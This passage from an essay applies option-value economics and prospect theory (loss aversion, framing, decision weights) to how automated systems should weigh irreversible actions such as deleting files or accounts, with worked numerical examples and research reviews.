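Learning has value only when the decision-maker is uncertain about something that matters, so it is worth nothing if the system already knows what the client will do. In the example, quasi-option value peaks at 49.5, when the chance of renewal is 45%. News is most useful there because, without it, keeping the files for good and deleting them next month have the same expected value. An overconfident system can miss this benefit. If it puts the chance of renewal at 5% when it is really 40%, it values waiting at 95.5 and deletes the folder, which costs the firm $34 on average.

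The decision-maker must also expect to learn something that could change the choice. If no news is coming, the system can get at most $90 by waiting, so it should delete now. The news does not have to be perfect. Suppose the system receives, instead of the client's decision, a forecast that is equally accurate whether or not the client is going to renew. Waiting beats immediate deletion if the forecast is right more than about 65% of the time. A forecast that could only lower the estimated chance of renewal from 40% to 30% or raise it to 44% would be worthless, since the system would delete the folder next month either way. A human review that always ends in approval is worthless for the same reason.

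Finally, waiting must not cost too much. If it reduces the saving from a later deletion by c dollars, waiting is worth 140 − 0.6c, which is more than 100 as long as c is below about 67. A cost that the firm has to pay whatever the client decides would have to be below 34. If the firm can save on storage only by deleting the folder today, the system is back to the now-or-never choice and should delete it.

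The calculation also assumes that the information arrives whatever the system does. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that this need not be true. When the main uncertainty is about the consequences of an act, acting may be the way to learn about them, which strengthens the case for it. For example, a bank that refuses every payment it finds suspicious may never discover how many were legitimate. If a small or reversible trial would provide the information, the bank can run one before it makes a larger commitment.

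### When delay does lasting damage

In the dam and folder examples, doing nothing keeps both choices open, but often it does not. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper considers an authority deciding whether to control pollution in a lake, where the irreversible damage comes from failing to act. The authority can build a treatment plant and stop using it if it later learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it lets the pollution continue and the lake trout die out, treating the water later may not bring them back. Here the prospect of learning can strengthen the case for acting now.

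The paper calls a period *critical* if failing to act in it means that acting later would never be worthwhile. In a critical period, future information can be useful only to an authority that acts, so taking learning into account can only favour action. Permanence here has the economic sense described earlier, so building a steel mill beside the lake is permanent if converting the mill would never be worthwhile.

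The direction is less clear when the damage becomes permanent only after a delay. An authority that does nothing this year may still use next year's research to intervene in time, so it also gets some value from learning. Fisher and Hanemann expect that controlling pollution would usually preserve more of that value, but they treat this as a question for case studies.

A bank handling a suspicious transfer faces a similar choice. Suppose a customer is sending $1,000 to a new recipient, with a 10% chance that the recipient is a fraudster and the money will be lost for good. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of $100. Refusing it permanently would cost a genuine customer $200, for an expected cost of $180, so if these were the only options, the bank should let the payment through. But if a one-day hold costs a genuine customer $50 and always reveals whether the recipient is a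 fraudster, its expected cost is $45, so here the chance to learn favours interfering with the payment.

The hold may do permanent harm too. If 5% of genuine customers would lose a house purchase because of it, at a cost of $2,000 each, the hold's expected cost rises by $90, to $135. The bank should then let the payment through. A rule that treated only the lost transfer as irreversible would wrongly hold the payment.

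Climate policy has the same structure on a larger scale. The OECD notes that money spent on emission cuts may be unrecoverable, and that warming during a delay may be irreversible. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, model a long-lived pollutant and an authority that can pay once for a permanent cut in emissions. They assume that the authority learns how the pollution is developing whether or not it pays. When uncertainty about the amount of pollution is small, they find no simple irreversibility effect, because the sunk cost of the cut is a reason to wait while the lasting pollution is a reason to act. When that uncertainty is large enough, the authority should cut emissions immediately.

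Saphores and Carr contrast this with an earlier model by Pindyck, in which greater uncertainty about the social cost of pollution leads to delay. Greater uncertainty can therefore favour opposite policies, depending on what is uncertain and how the model represents it. A designer cannot settle such a case by telling the system to prefer whichever option looks reversible.

### Choices of degree

Much of the argument so far has involved all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a folder. For these choices, Epstein (1980) proves in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that if one option permanently fixes the later choice and the other leaves it open, expecting better information can never make the irreversible option more attractive. The result can fail when the decision-maker chooses an amount, such as how much money to spend or land to develop.

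In Epstein's test, let x be the amount held in reserve in the first period, and let J be the highest expected value the decision-maker can obtain later, given x and the probabilities it assigns after hearing the news. The slope of J with respect to x is the later benefit of one more unit in reserve. If this slope is a convex function of the probabilities, meaning that its average over the possible news is at least its value at the average probabilities, better information never reduces the best reserve. If the slope is concave, better information never increases the best reserve. If it is neither, better information can raise or lower the best reserve.

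One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn the highways back into farms. Keeping an extra field helps later if the news is good for farming, and does no harm in the later period if the news is good for highways, because the planner can pave the field then. This makes the slope convex, so the planner paves less now when more information is on the way.

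The opposite can happen with household savings. Suppose a person has $100 to spend over three periods and gets satisfaction of −1/c from spending c dollars in a period. Money saved in the first period earns nothing, while money saved in the second either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal probability. The person should save about $71.10 in the first period if they will not know the return before deciding how much to spend in the second, and about $70.30 if they will. The prospect of learning slightly increases first-period spending, even though spending is irreversible, because a person who knows the return can divide the remaining money better and so needs to save slightly less.

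Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. The savings exception arises when people strongly prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. In simulations that separated this preference from risk aversion, the preference for even spending caused the exception. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the irreversibility effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible.

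The savings example partly supports their view, since even a very uncertain return changed the first decision by less than a dollar. But the preference behind the exception is understandable. Someone who depends on a monthly benefit can't easily go without food in March in exchange for a larger payment in June. A system that manages household budgets should test the effect of learning directly, while one that decides whether to delete an account can usually rely on the all-or-nothing result.

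### Estimates of the value of waiting

Few studies have measured quasi-option value. The OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it than if that value were known. But this effect mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how quickly its value would rise as forests became scarcer.

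Corrigan and colleagues obtained a much larger figure in a 2008 survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. They examined how much compensation people required to commit to an improvement now instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value to them. According to the OECD, this "commitment cost" was over 75% of people's average total willingness to pay for the options to improve the lake. The survey had only 158 respondents and relied on what people said they would pay, so the figure is uncertain.

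The studies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Bulte and colleagues estimated how learning would affect the best use of a forest, while Corrigan and colleagues estimated what people wanted in return for giving up a delay. Neither study provides a percentage that a designer could add to the cost of an automated decision.

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper shows how such an estimate depends on its assumptions. Their partly hypothetical example concerns the Mexican habitat of a wild relative of corn, which might help breeders produce a cheaper crop. They assume a 25% chance that preserving the habitat will bring any benefit. The expected future benefit of developing the land is $3.111 billion, far more than the $0.763 billion expected from preserving it, but the option value is still $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore develop the land now only if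 doing so brings at least $0.328 billion more in immediate benefits than preserving it. Waiting has value despite the low chance of success because the planner can still develop the land if the research fails.

### A machine that is unsure what people value

These models can include uncertainty about values as well as facts. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper includes the possibility that an authority will learn how much future generations care about a lake. An automated system faces similar uncertainty when it can predict exactly what an act will do but not how much the people affected would mind.

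Suppose the folder contains photographs, and 0.4 is now the probability that the owner cares about them. The other numbers stay the same. If the system announces its plan and the owner always objects when the photographs matter, waiting for a correction is again worth 134. The system has a reason to let the owner correct it even though it only maximizes expected value, because the correction helps it choose what the owner wants.

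Owners do not always notice a message. Let q be the probability that an owner who cares about the photographs will object in time, and assume that owners who don't care never object. Waiting is then worth 90 + 44q, which is more than 100 if q is above about 23%. Above that level, the system should wait even if most owners would miss the warning. Below it, the warning does not justify the delay, although a better warning might.

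The system must also interpret silence correctly. If half of the owners who care would object, silence lowers the chance that the photographs matter from 40% to 25%, not to zero. At 25%, deleting the folder is still the better choice in this example. But a system that recorded each silence as proof of indifference would soon underestimate the chance that other folders matter, and would stop asking about them when it should still ask.

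In principle, one correction can inform many decisions. If an answer about one folder shows what the owner thinks of ten similar ones, waiting before deleting any of them gains $340 instead of $34. A question can therefore be worth asking even if it would not be worth asking about a single folder. The gain depends on the folders being alike. An owner who does not mind losing holiday photographs may feel differently about photographs of a parent who has died.

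When an act is easy to undo, the system can often act first and accept corrections afterwards. By the earlier calculation, deleting the folder immediately is better if recovery costs less than $15 and the owner will notice the loss in time. But someone other than the system must be able to undo the act. A backup that only the system can find does not help an owner who wants the photographs back after the firm has switched the system off.

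This reason for caution disappears if the system becomes certain. A system that assigns zero probability to the owner caring about the photographs calculates no benefit from a correction, even if the owner does care. Uncertainty also doesn't justify keeping everything forever. Keeping the folder permanently is worth only 80, less than deleting it immediately, because waiting helps only if the system eventually uses what it learns.

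Some questions about values will not be answered in time. The owner may have died, or the people who would care may not yet be born. If waiting will reveal nothing about what they want, quasi-option value is zero, and any case for preserving the photographs has to rest on the expected loss.

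## What prospect theory says about losses

One way to raise that expected loss is to count losses for more than gains, as people often seem to do. The best-known account of this tendency, called loss aversion, is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. The theory describes how people choose between risky options but doesn't address whether they choose well. Loss aversion is only one part of it, and some of the other parts describe tendencies that lead people to take risks, rather than avoid them, when they face losses.

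### Reference points, values and decision weights

Standard economic theory judges an outcome by the total wealth it leaves a person with, while prospect theory judges it as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, illustrate the difference with fictional brothers who have each inherited €1,000. When one brother considers losing €100, he thinks of the €900 he would still have. Another, who chooses as prospect theory predicts, thinks only of the missing €100. The reference point is often a person's current wealth, but expectations can move it. If the second brother expects a bonus of €100 and receives €10, he may feel that he has lost €90.

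A value function then turns each gain or loss, x, into a subjective value, v(x). Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, use this form:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) median estimates are 0.88 for both α and β, the exponents applied to gains and losses, and 2.25 for λ, the coefficient of loss aversion. With these estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, which is 2.25 times as large in magnitude.

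Because the exponents are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, a property called *diminishing sensitivity*. The first $100 of a loss lowers value by 129.5, and the second $100 lowers it by another 108.8.

People also respond to probabilities unevenly. In prospect theory a *decision weight*, π(p), takes the place of the probability p. (It is different from a weight on the cost of an outcome, which leaves the probability alone.) The 1992 formula is

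π(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where the median estimate of c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a loss gets a decision weight of about 0.11, a 50% chance gets 0.45 and a 95% chance gets 0.85. People therefore overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones.

When an option has several possible losses, the 1992 version ranks them from the worst down. For example, an option might carry a 10% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50. The $100 loss gets the decision weight of a 10% chance, 0.170. The $50 loss gets only the difference between the decision weights of a 20% chance and a 10% chance, which is 0.257 − 0.170 = 0.087. The $100 loss therefore gets almost twice the weight of the $50 loss, although the two are equally likely.

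Tversky and Kahneman say their formula fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Below that range, people may greatly overweight a probability or ignore it altogether. Many irreversible harms from automated systems are rare, so the theory is least reliable for some of the harms that most concern designers.

### The choices behind the theory

Kahneman and Tversky started from simple choices on paper. In a pair of problems from 1979, which Lejarraga and Hertwig describe, 95 people chose between a sure gain of 3,000 and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. Most of them (80%) took the sure gain, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the same amounts were losses, 92% chose the gamble, although its average loss of 3,200 was larger than the sure loss of 3,000.

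The 1992 estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then repeated this with more closely spaced amounts to find the sure amount they considered equivalent to the gamble. For the median student, a 50% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $42 for certain. A 1% chance of losing $400, which has an expected loss of $4, was as bad as losing $14 for certain.

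In these answers, the students generally took risks to avoid likely losses but paid to avoid unlikely ones. With gains, they generally avoided risk when the gain was likely and took risks when it was unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman found all four tendencies in 22 of the 25 students.

To measure loss aversion, Tversky and Kahneman needed bets that could either win or lose money. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome paid at least $202. With the median parameters, however, the formulas give a required gain of about $274. The parameters summarise the students' choices only roughly, and a designer who copied them into a machine would make it more reluctant to bet than the students were.

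Much of this evidence has held up. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts, though some effects were smaller than in the original. Ruggeri and colleagues list six effects that the contrasts cover. These include the overweighting of small probabilities and the switch between gains and losses, but not loss aversion. The study is strong evidence for other parts of prospect theory, but it is not evidence for any particular value of λ.

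*Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication of problems from the economist Richard Thaler's 1999 review of mental accounting, reports a more mixed result. When a problem concerned gains, 84% of participants avoided risk, compared with 56% when it concerned losses. The difference was in the predicted direction, but most participants still avoided risk with losses, so the tendency to gamble on a loss is much stronger for some problems and some groups of people than for others.

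### The size of λ

Many researchers still use 2.25 as the standard value of λ, even though it came from a small group. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles from 1992 to 2017. They estimated a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

This interval describes the average and is a poor guide to any particular person or situation. In Brown and colleagues' 2021 working paper, the individual estimates run from 0.04 to 23.46, with a median of 1.69 when each group of participants counts once. About 94% are above 1, the value at which losses and gains count equally. The mean also depends on the statistical model, and a simpler one that treats every estimate as independent and normally distributed gives 1.81.

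Earlier meta-analyses found lower figures. According to the working paper, Neumann and Böckenholt's 2014 meta-analysis of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices found a λ of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. In 2018 Walasek and colleagues fitted one version of prospect theory to the raw data from 17 articles on bets with both gains and losses, and found an average λ of 1.31.

The choice between these figures would affect a rule that used λ as a weight. Suppose the company in the account example treats wrongful deletion as a loss and removing a fraudulent account as a gain, and multiplies only the loss by λ. With L = 9 and M = 1, the threshold for deletion is 92.2% if λ is 1.31, 94.6% if it is 1.955 and 95.3% if it is 2.25. At the lowest threshold the company accepts about one wrongful deletion in 13, and at the highest about one in 21.

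Some psychologists doubt that loss aversion is a general trait. Lejarraga and Hertwig review the dispute. In 2013, Yechiam and Hochman examined 24 studies that offered equal chances of winning and losing the same amount, and only four found loss-averse choices. In 2018, Yechiam re-examined the early studies cited in 1979 by Kahneman and Tversky and concluded that Kahneman and Tversky had over-interpreted them. Gal and Rucker argued the same year that people believe in loss aversion because it is intuitively appealing, and wrongly extend it to everyday situations.

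Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of bets. Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion when possible gains went up to $40 and possible losses only to $20, but not when both had the same range. In the first case, a $15 loss is among the worst results, while a $15 gain is unremarkable. If people judge amounts partly by their rank among those on offer, offering larger gains than losses will itself produce some loss aversion. Ert and Erev found that loss aversion was also unlikely in certain other conditions, such as when people received feedback on their decisions.

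The critics' findings are hard to reconcile with a fixed λ that a designer could look up and use, but they don't show that losses and gains always count equally. The meta-analysis covers far more kinds of study than the review of symmetric bets, and most of its estimates of λ are above 1. But it includes only what researchers chose to measure and publish, and an average of studies with unsuitable bets would share their bias. Both sets of results fit a λ that is moderate on average but varies a great deal with the situation.

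Researchers also sometimes confuse loss aversion with risk aversion. The first brother in Lejarraga and Hertwig's example has no special dislike of losses. He values wealth by its square root, so each additional euro is worth less to him. If he has €1,000, losing €100 reduces his satisfaction 1.05 times as much as gaining €100 would increase it. If he has only €100, the ratio is 2.4, above Tversky and Kahneman's λ. Researchers who found this ratio in poor households might call it loss aversion, although it would shrink as the households became richer.

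A third brother judges money by its effect on his chance of survival, as in a theory from behavioural ecology. A loss matters more to him than an equal gain if he has a little more than he needs to live, but the gain matters more if he has too little, since it could give him enough. Irreversibility does play a part here, because he is trying to avoid death. But it can make him seek risk as well as avoid it, and the explanation does not involve λ.

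Lejarraga and Hertwig also describe an *attention-aversion gap*, in which people attend more closely to losses than to gains even when their choices show no loss aversion. In an automated system, this would be closer to giving losses extra scrutiny than to giving them extra weight.

### A formula with no term for permanence

The value function depends on how far an outcome falls below the reference point, and has no term for whether anyone can undo the loss. Suppose a shop loses $900 of orders while its account is suspended for a week, and a hobbyist permanently loses an account worth $900 to them. Prospect theory multiplies both losses by the same λ, even though only the shop gets its account back.

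In the account example, L was 9 for a permanent deletion and 1.5 for one that staff could reverse, a ratio of 6. Multiplying both by 2.25 doesn't change the ratio, but raising them to the power of 0.88 reduces it to about 4.8. If people judge the total loss as a single amount, diminishing sensitivity makes permanence count for less than it does under expected value.

Loss aversion can even favour an irreversible act, depending on the reference point. In one version of the earlier example, the system must decide now or never whether to delete the folder of old project files. If the reference point is keeping the folder, deletion leaves the firm $100 better off if the client does not renew (probability 0.6) and $100 worse off if the client does. The expected gain from deletion is $20. On the 1992 parameters, however, the gain contributes 27.3 and the loss −50.7, so deletion has a value of −23.4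 and the system keeps the folder. It would do so for any λ above about 1.2.

If the firm has already counted the $100 saving in its budget, deletion becomes the reference point. Keeping the folder would then leave the firm $100 worse off with probability 0.6 and $100 better off with probability 0.4. The value of keeping it is −45.8, so the system deletes the folder. Deletion is as permanent as before, and the money at stake is the same. Loss aversion favors whichever state the firm takes as its reference point, which is now the one without the files.

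The choice of reference point matters for systems whose designers define it without much thought. A clean-up tool that starts from a target amount of free storage counts every file it keeps as a shortfall, while one that starts from the files on the disk counts each deletion as a possible loss. With the same λ, the two tools could reach opposite decisions about whether to delete the only copy of a document.

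### Choosing between two losses

Automated systems often choose between options that can lead to harm or no change, but never to a gain. Loss aversion doesn't affect these choices, because its factor λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels when the system compares them. Brown and colleagues note that, for the same reason, researchers can estimate λ in experiments only from options that combine gains and losses.

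Suppose an agent has sent $100 to the wrong recipient. It can accept the loss, or it can try a correction that has an even chance of recovering everything and an even chance of raising the loss to $210. The gamble has a higher expected loss, $105. But on the 1992 parameters, accepting the loss has a value of −129.5, and the gamble has a value of 0.454 × −2.25 × 210^0.88, or about −112.9. An agent that copied the median student would therefore gamble, and would prefer the gamble until the larger loss reached about $245.

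Two parts of the theory produce this result. Diminishing sensitivity makes a loss of $210 less than twice as bad as a loss of $100. That alone would justify risking a 50% chance of losing up to about $220 to avoid a sure loss of $100. Underweighting the 50% chance raises that limit further. A higher λ makes no difference, even though it might seem to describe a more cautious agent.

Overweighting small probabilities has the opposite effect. The table below compares a sure loss of $100, which has a value of −129.5, with gambles that have the same expected loss.

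| Gamble | Decision weight of the loss | Value of the gamble | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of losing $133 | 0.626 | −104.5 | Gamble |
| 50% chance of losing $200 | 0.454 | −108.2 | Gamble |
| 25% chance of losing $400 | 0.294 | −128.7 | Gamble, barely |
| 10% chance of losing $1,000 | 0.170 | −167.1 | Sure loss |
| 5% chance of losing $2,000 | 0.111 | −201.4 | Sure loss |

When the probability of a large loss is below about 25%, people would accept a moderate certain loss to avoid the risk, as they do when they buy insurance. Above that, they would gamble. Under prospect theory, the case for caution about a possible irreversible harm therefore depends on how likely the harm is and how much would be lost by avoiding it.

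Deletion of a suspicious account belongs to the cautious part of the range. If the company counts both errors as losses and correct decisions as zero, it should delete when π(1 − p) × L^0.88 is less than π(p) × M^0.88. The two decision weights have the same denominator, so the condition simplifies to

p/(1 − p) > (L/M)^(0.88/0.69)

For L = 9 and M = 1, the right-hand side is about 16.5, which gives a threshold of 94.3% instead of 90% under expected value. For an account that staff can restore, with L = 1.5, the threshold rises only from 60% to 62.6%. The company would get the same thresholds from weights of 1.83 and 1.12.

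Prospect theory therefore does imply more extra caution for the permanent deletion than for the reversible one, but this comes from the size of the loss and the small chance of error, since λ does not appear in the condition. With diminishing sensitivity alone, the threshold for a permanent deletion would fall to 87.4%. The adjustment also reverses when the missed fraud is the larger harm. If L is 1 and M is 9, the probability of fraud needed for deletion is 10% under expected value but only 5.7% under the formula, even if the deletion is permanent and the company could later recover what the fraud cost.

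### People gamble with irreversible losses too

The same tendency appears when the losses are deaths rather than money. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain.

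Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble, whereas most of the first group had chosen the certain option. The deaths were irreversible in both versions, but the new wording moved the reference point from everybody dying to nobody dying.

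Incomplete wording can't fully explain the framing effect. The original phrase about saving 200 people doesn't mention the other 400, and readers might make different assumptions about them. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the effect persists when the descriptions give the full outcomes of both options in matching terms. DeKay adds that the 2024 findings these experiments replicate challenge the usual explanations of the effect. The evidence for the pattern of choices is therefore stronger than the evidence for prospect theory's explanation of it.

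Certainty also affects these choices. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When both probabilities were a tenth as large, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The ratio of the probabilities is the same in both problems, so a rule based on expected value would make the same choice in each.

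An even clearer problem arises when people make several choices separately. In the same 1981 paper, 150 people faced two decisions together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Of the whole group, 73% chose both the sure gain and the risky loss. This combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair of choices gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When the researchers presented the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. A system that copied people's separate choices would repeat the mistake in every similar pair of decisions.

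### Experiments on reversibility

There is very little direct evidence that people weigh a loss more heavily because it is irreversible. None of the experiments described so far compares a loss that people can undo with an equally large loss that they can't. The disease problem shows that irreversibility is not enough to make people cautious, but it has no version with reversible harm, so it cannot show what effect irreversibility has.

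The estimates of λ are no more helpful. Of the 185 studies in Brown and colleagues' working paper, 154 used money as the reward and only two used health. Other money can replace what a participant loses, so the studies cannot show whether the average of 1.955 is too low for the loss of a parent's photographs or about right.

A direct test would have to separate the effect of permanence from the effects of duration and learning. For each participant, an experimenter could find a temporary loss and a permanent loss that the participant considers equally bad overall, then measure how much they would pay to avoid a 10% chance of each. No new information should arrive in between, because otherwise a higher payment might reflect the value of keeping an option open. If the losses were not matched, as in a choice between losing a phone for a day and losing it for good, participants might pay more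 only because the permanent loss lasts longer. If they still paid more under these controls, permanence would be affecting their choices beyond how bad they considered the loss overall.

The best-known experiments that vary reversibility measured how satisfied people were with a choice, not how heavily they weighed a loss. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose which of two of their own prints to keep. Only some could change their minds afterwards. The students whose choice was final ended up liking their print more. People who predicted their own feelings did not expect this, and people tended to want the chance to change their minds.

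These results make it harder to infer what people lose from what they say they want. Someone may ask for a reversible choice and then be happier with a permanent one, perhaps because they stop comparing it with the alternative. In prospect theory's terms, their reference point may have moved to the print they kept. But in the experiment, the student had made both prints and might have been glad to own either. When a system deletes someone's only copies, that person has no part in the choice and has nothing left to grow fond of, so the finding gives a designer little reason to expect them to adapt in the same way.

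## Whether loss aversion is a preference or a mistake

Even an exact measure of how much more people weigh losses than gains would not settle whether a machine should do the same. The argument for copying people runs as follows:

1. An automated system should serve the preferences of the people it affects.
2. People give losses more weight than equal gains.
3. The system should therefore give losses more weight too.

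The conclusion follows only if the extra weight on losses is part of what people want, and not a mistake in how they choose. Someone who keeps entering the wrong month when booking trains doesn't prefer to travel in that month, and an assistant that learned the habit would serve them badly. One sign of a mistake is that people stop making it once they see the choice clearly. When Tversky and Kahneman combined their two gambles into one problem, everyone avoided the inferior pair that most people had picked when the gambles were presented separately. Is loss aversion a mistake of this kind?

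### Choices that change with the wording

The best evidence that loss aversion is a mistake comes from choices that change when only the description does. Bostrom and Ord (2006) recall in *The Reversal Test* that credit card companies lobbied to have the difference between a product's cash price and its card price called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge". A customer who pays by card spends the same under either label, but a surcharge feels like a loss, while a missed discount feels like a gain they didn't get. An assistant that copied the customer's reaction might pay by card in one shop and look for a cash machine in another, although both shops charged the same cash and card prices.

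Expertise does not remove the effect. Bostrom and Ord cite a lung cancer study in which both doctors' and patients' preferences between surgery and radiation varied markedly depending on whether the researchers gave the chances of dying or of surviving. Tversky and Kahneman compare such reversals to a change of viewpoint that makes the lower of two mountains look taller. When two descriptions of the same outcomes lead people to opposite choices, a system cannot follow both choices, and the outcomes give it no reason to prefer one description.

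Wording can also affect which safeguards people choose. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it worked fully against one of two equally common virus strains. A company could make the same mistake with checks on account deletions. A check that catches every error of one type may look better than one that catches half of all errors, even if both save the same number of accounts.

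But not all of these reversals count against loss aversion. The most famous, the disease problem, does not depend on λ, the coefficient of loss aversion, because λ has no effect on a choice between two losses. The card surcharge is more relevant, because the label determines whether the customer sees a loss at all, but it shows only that a reference point can be arbitrary. If a family has lived in a house for twenty years, a label will not change their reference point much, and they may still strongly dislike losing the house however long they reflect on it.

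### Correcting people's answers before advising them

Some decision analysts treat loss aversion as a distortion to remove. Two standard ways of asking how much someone values an outcome give different answers, although they should agree if people maximise expected utility. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) correct the answers using prospect theory's estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting, then use expected utility to recommend a decision. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy.

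A simplified example, which ignores probability weighting, shows how such a correction can change advice. Suppose a fault has damaged a user's account. A technician can recover the contacts for certain or try to recover everything, but a failed attempt would destroy the contacts too. Let a full recovery be worth 1, a total loss 0, and the contacts alone U. The assistant asks what chance of full recovery would make the attempt as attractive as recovering only the contacts, and the user replies 69%. Taken at face value, this answer means U is 0.69.

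But the user may already think of the contacts as safe. In that case a failed attempt is a loss of U, which counts λ times, and a successful one is a gain of 1 − U. If p is the chance the user named, the two sides balance when

p(1 − U) = λ(1 − p)U

With p = 0.69 and λ = 2.25, U is about 0.50. If the attempt has a 60% chance of success, an assistant using the uncorrected figure would save the contacts, while one using the corrected figure would risk them. With λ = 1.31, one of the lower published estimates, U is 0.63 and the assistant should save the contacts. An assistant that corrects for loss aversion with the wrong λ can therefore give worse advice than one that makes no correction.

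The experiment shows that prospect theory can explain why the two methods disagree. It does not prove that loss aversion is an error, because the correction assumes that expected utility is the right standard for advice. Someone who thinks losing the contacts really would hurt more than the formula implies will object that the correction leaves out a real harm. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend corrected values when interactive sessions with the person are not possible. An assistant that can talk to its user should first explain both outcomes and ask again.

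### Losses that hurt more when they come

The case for treating loss aversion as a preference rests on how losses and gains feel. Tversky and Kahneman say that losing a sum of money generally causes more displeasure than winning it causes pleasure, and that people's reluctance to accept fair bets reflects this. If so, a person who turns down a fair bet may be correctly predicting how they would feel. But refusing a bet is a choice, and people can also make it because they overestimate how bad losing would feel.

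Bostrom and Ord allow that loss aversion can be either a preference or a mistake. They describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. The students may have grown attached to their gifts, and Bostrom and Ord accept that such an attachment need not be irrational. They add that emotional reactions are among the consequences of a decision, but that a decision-maker can misjudge how strong those reactions will be. They also cite evidence that people systematically overestimate how long emotional reactions last.

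If the distress is real, a designer should add it to L, the harm from a wrongful deletion, for as long as it lasts. In the earlier formula for lasting harms, a user who permanently loses an account loses 0.09 per period, or 9 in total. Suppose the loss at first feels 2.25 times as bad, and the extra distress has a 10% chance of ending in each period. The distress then adds 0.1125 per period at first and about 1.03 in total. This raises L from 9 to about 10, which has the same effect as giving the original L a weight of 1.11.

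For an account with a 5% chance of restoration per period, L was about 1.5. If restoration also ends the distress, the distress adds 0.73, equivalent to weighting the loss by about 1.5. Distress that fades therefore increases the harm of a temporary loss by a larger proportion than that of a permanent one. A designer who multiplied both losses by 2.25 would overstate the distress in both cases, more so for the permanent loss.

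A system might also have a reason, independent of feelings of loss, to copy its user's attitudes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes an AI agent that acts as someone's representative, as an attorney or a personal assistant does, from one that is only a tool. If a representative is far bolder or more cautious than its client, the client may be unable to identify with its actions or share responsibility for them. A personal assistant therefore has some reason to respect an attitude its user endorses, even if an economist would call it a bias. This argument gives much less guidance for the company's deletion system, which does not represent the user whose account it is about to delete.

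### How the answer changes a policy

Economists have recently tried to calculate how much the dispute matters. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, write a person's welfare as the ordinary value of what they have, plus π times the extra value or cost they attach to gains and losses. If loss aversion is a genuine preference, π is 1. If it is a mistake, π is 0, and the extra term affects what people do but not how well off they are. (This π is unrelated to the decision weights of prospect theory.)

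Reck and Seibold apply the model to retirement in Germany. Workers born in 1946 were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they turned 65, the normal retirement age, as the surrounding pattern of retirements would predict, even though they had a financial reason not to retire then. Reck and Seibold infer that workers treat 65 as a reference point and see retiring any later as a loss of leisure.

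In a 2023 working paper, Reck and Seibold simulate two reforms that each make people retire 4.5 months later on average. One raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66, without the benefit cuts that usually come with such a change. The other keeps it at 65 but increases the pension bonus for working longer from 6% to 10.44% a year.

| Change in total welfare per worker | Retirement age raised to 66 | Larger bonus for working longer |
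|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion is a mistake (π = 0) | +€7,638 | +€8,219 |
| Loss aversion is a preference (π = 1) | +€8,749 | −€523 |

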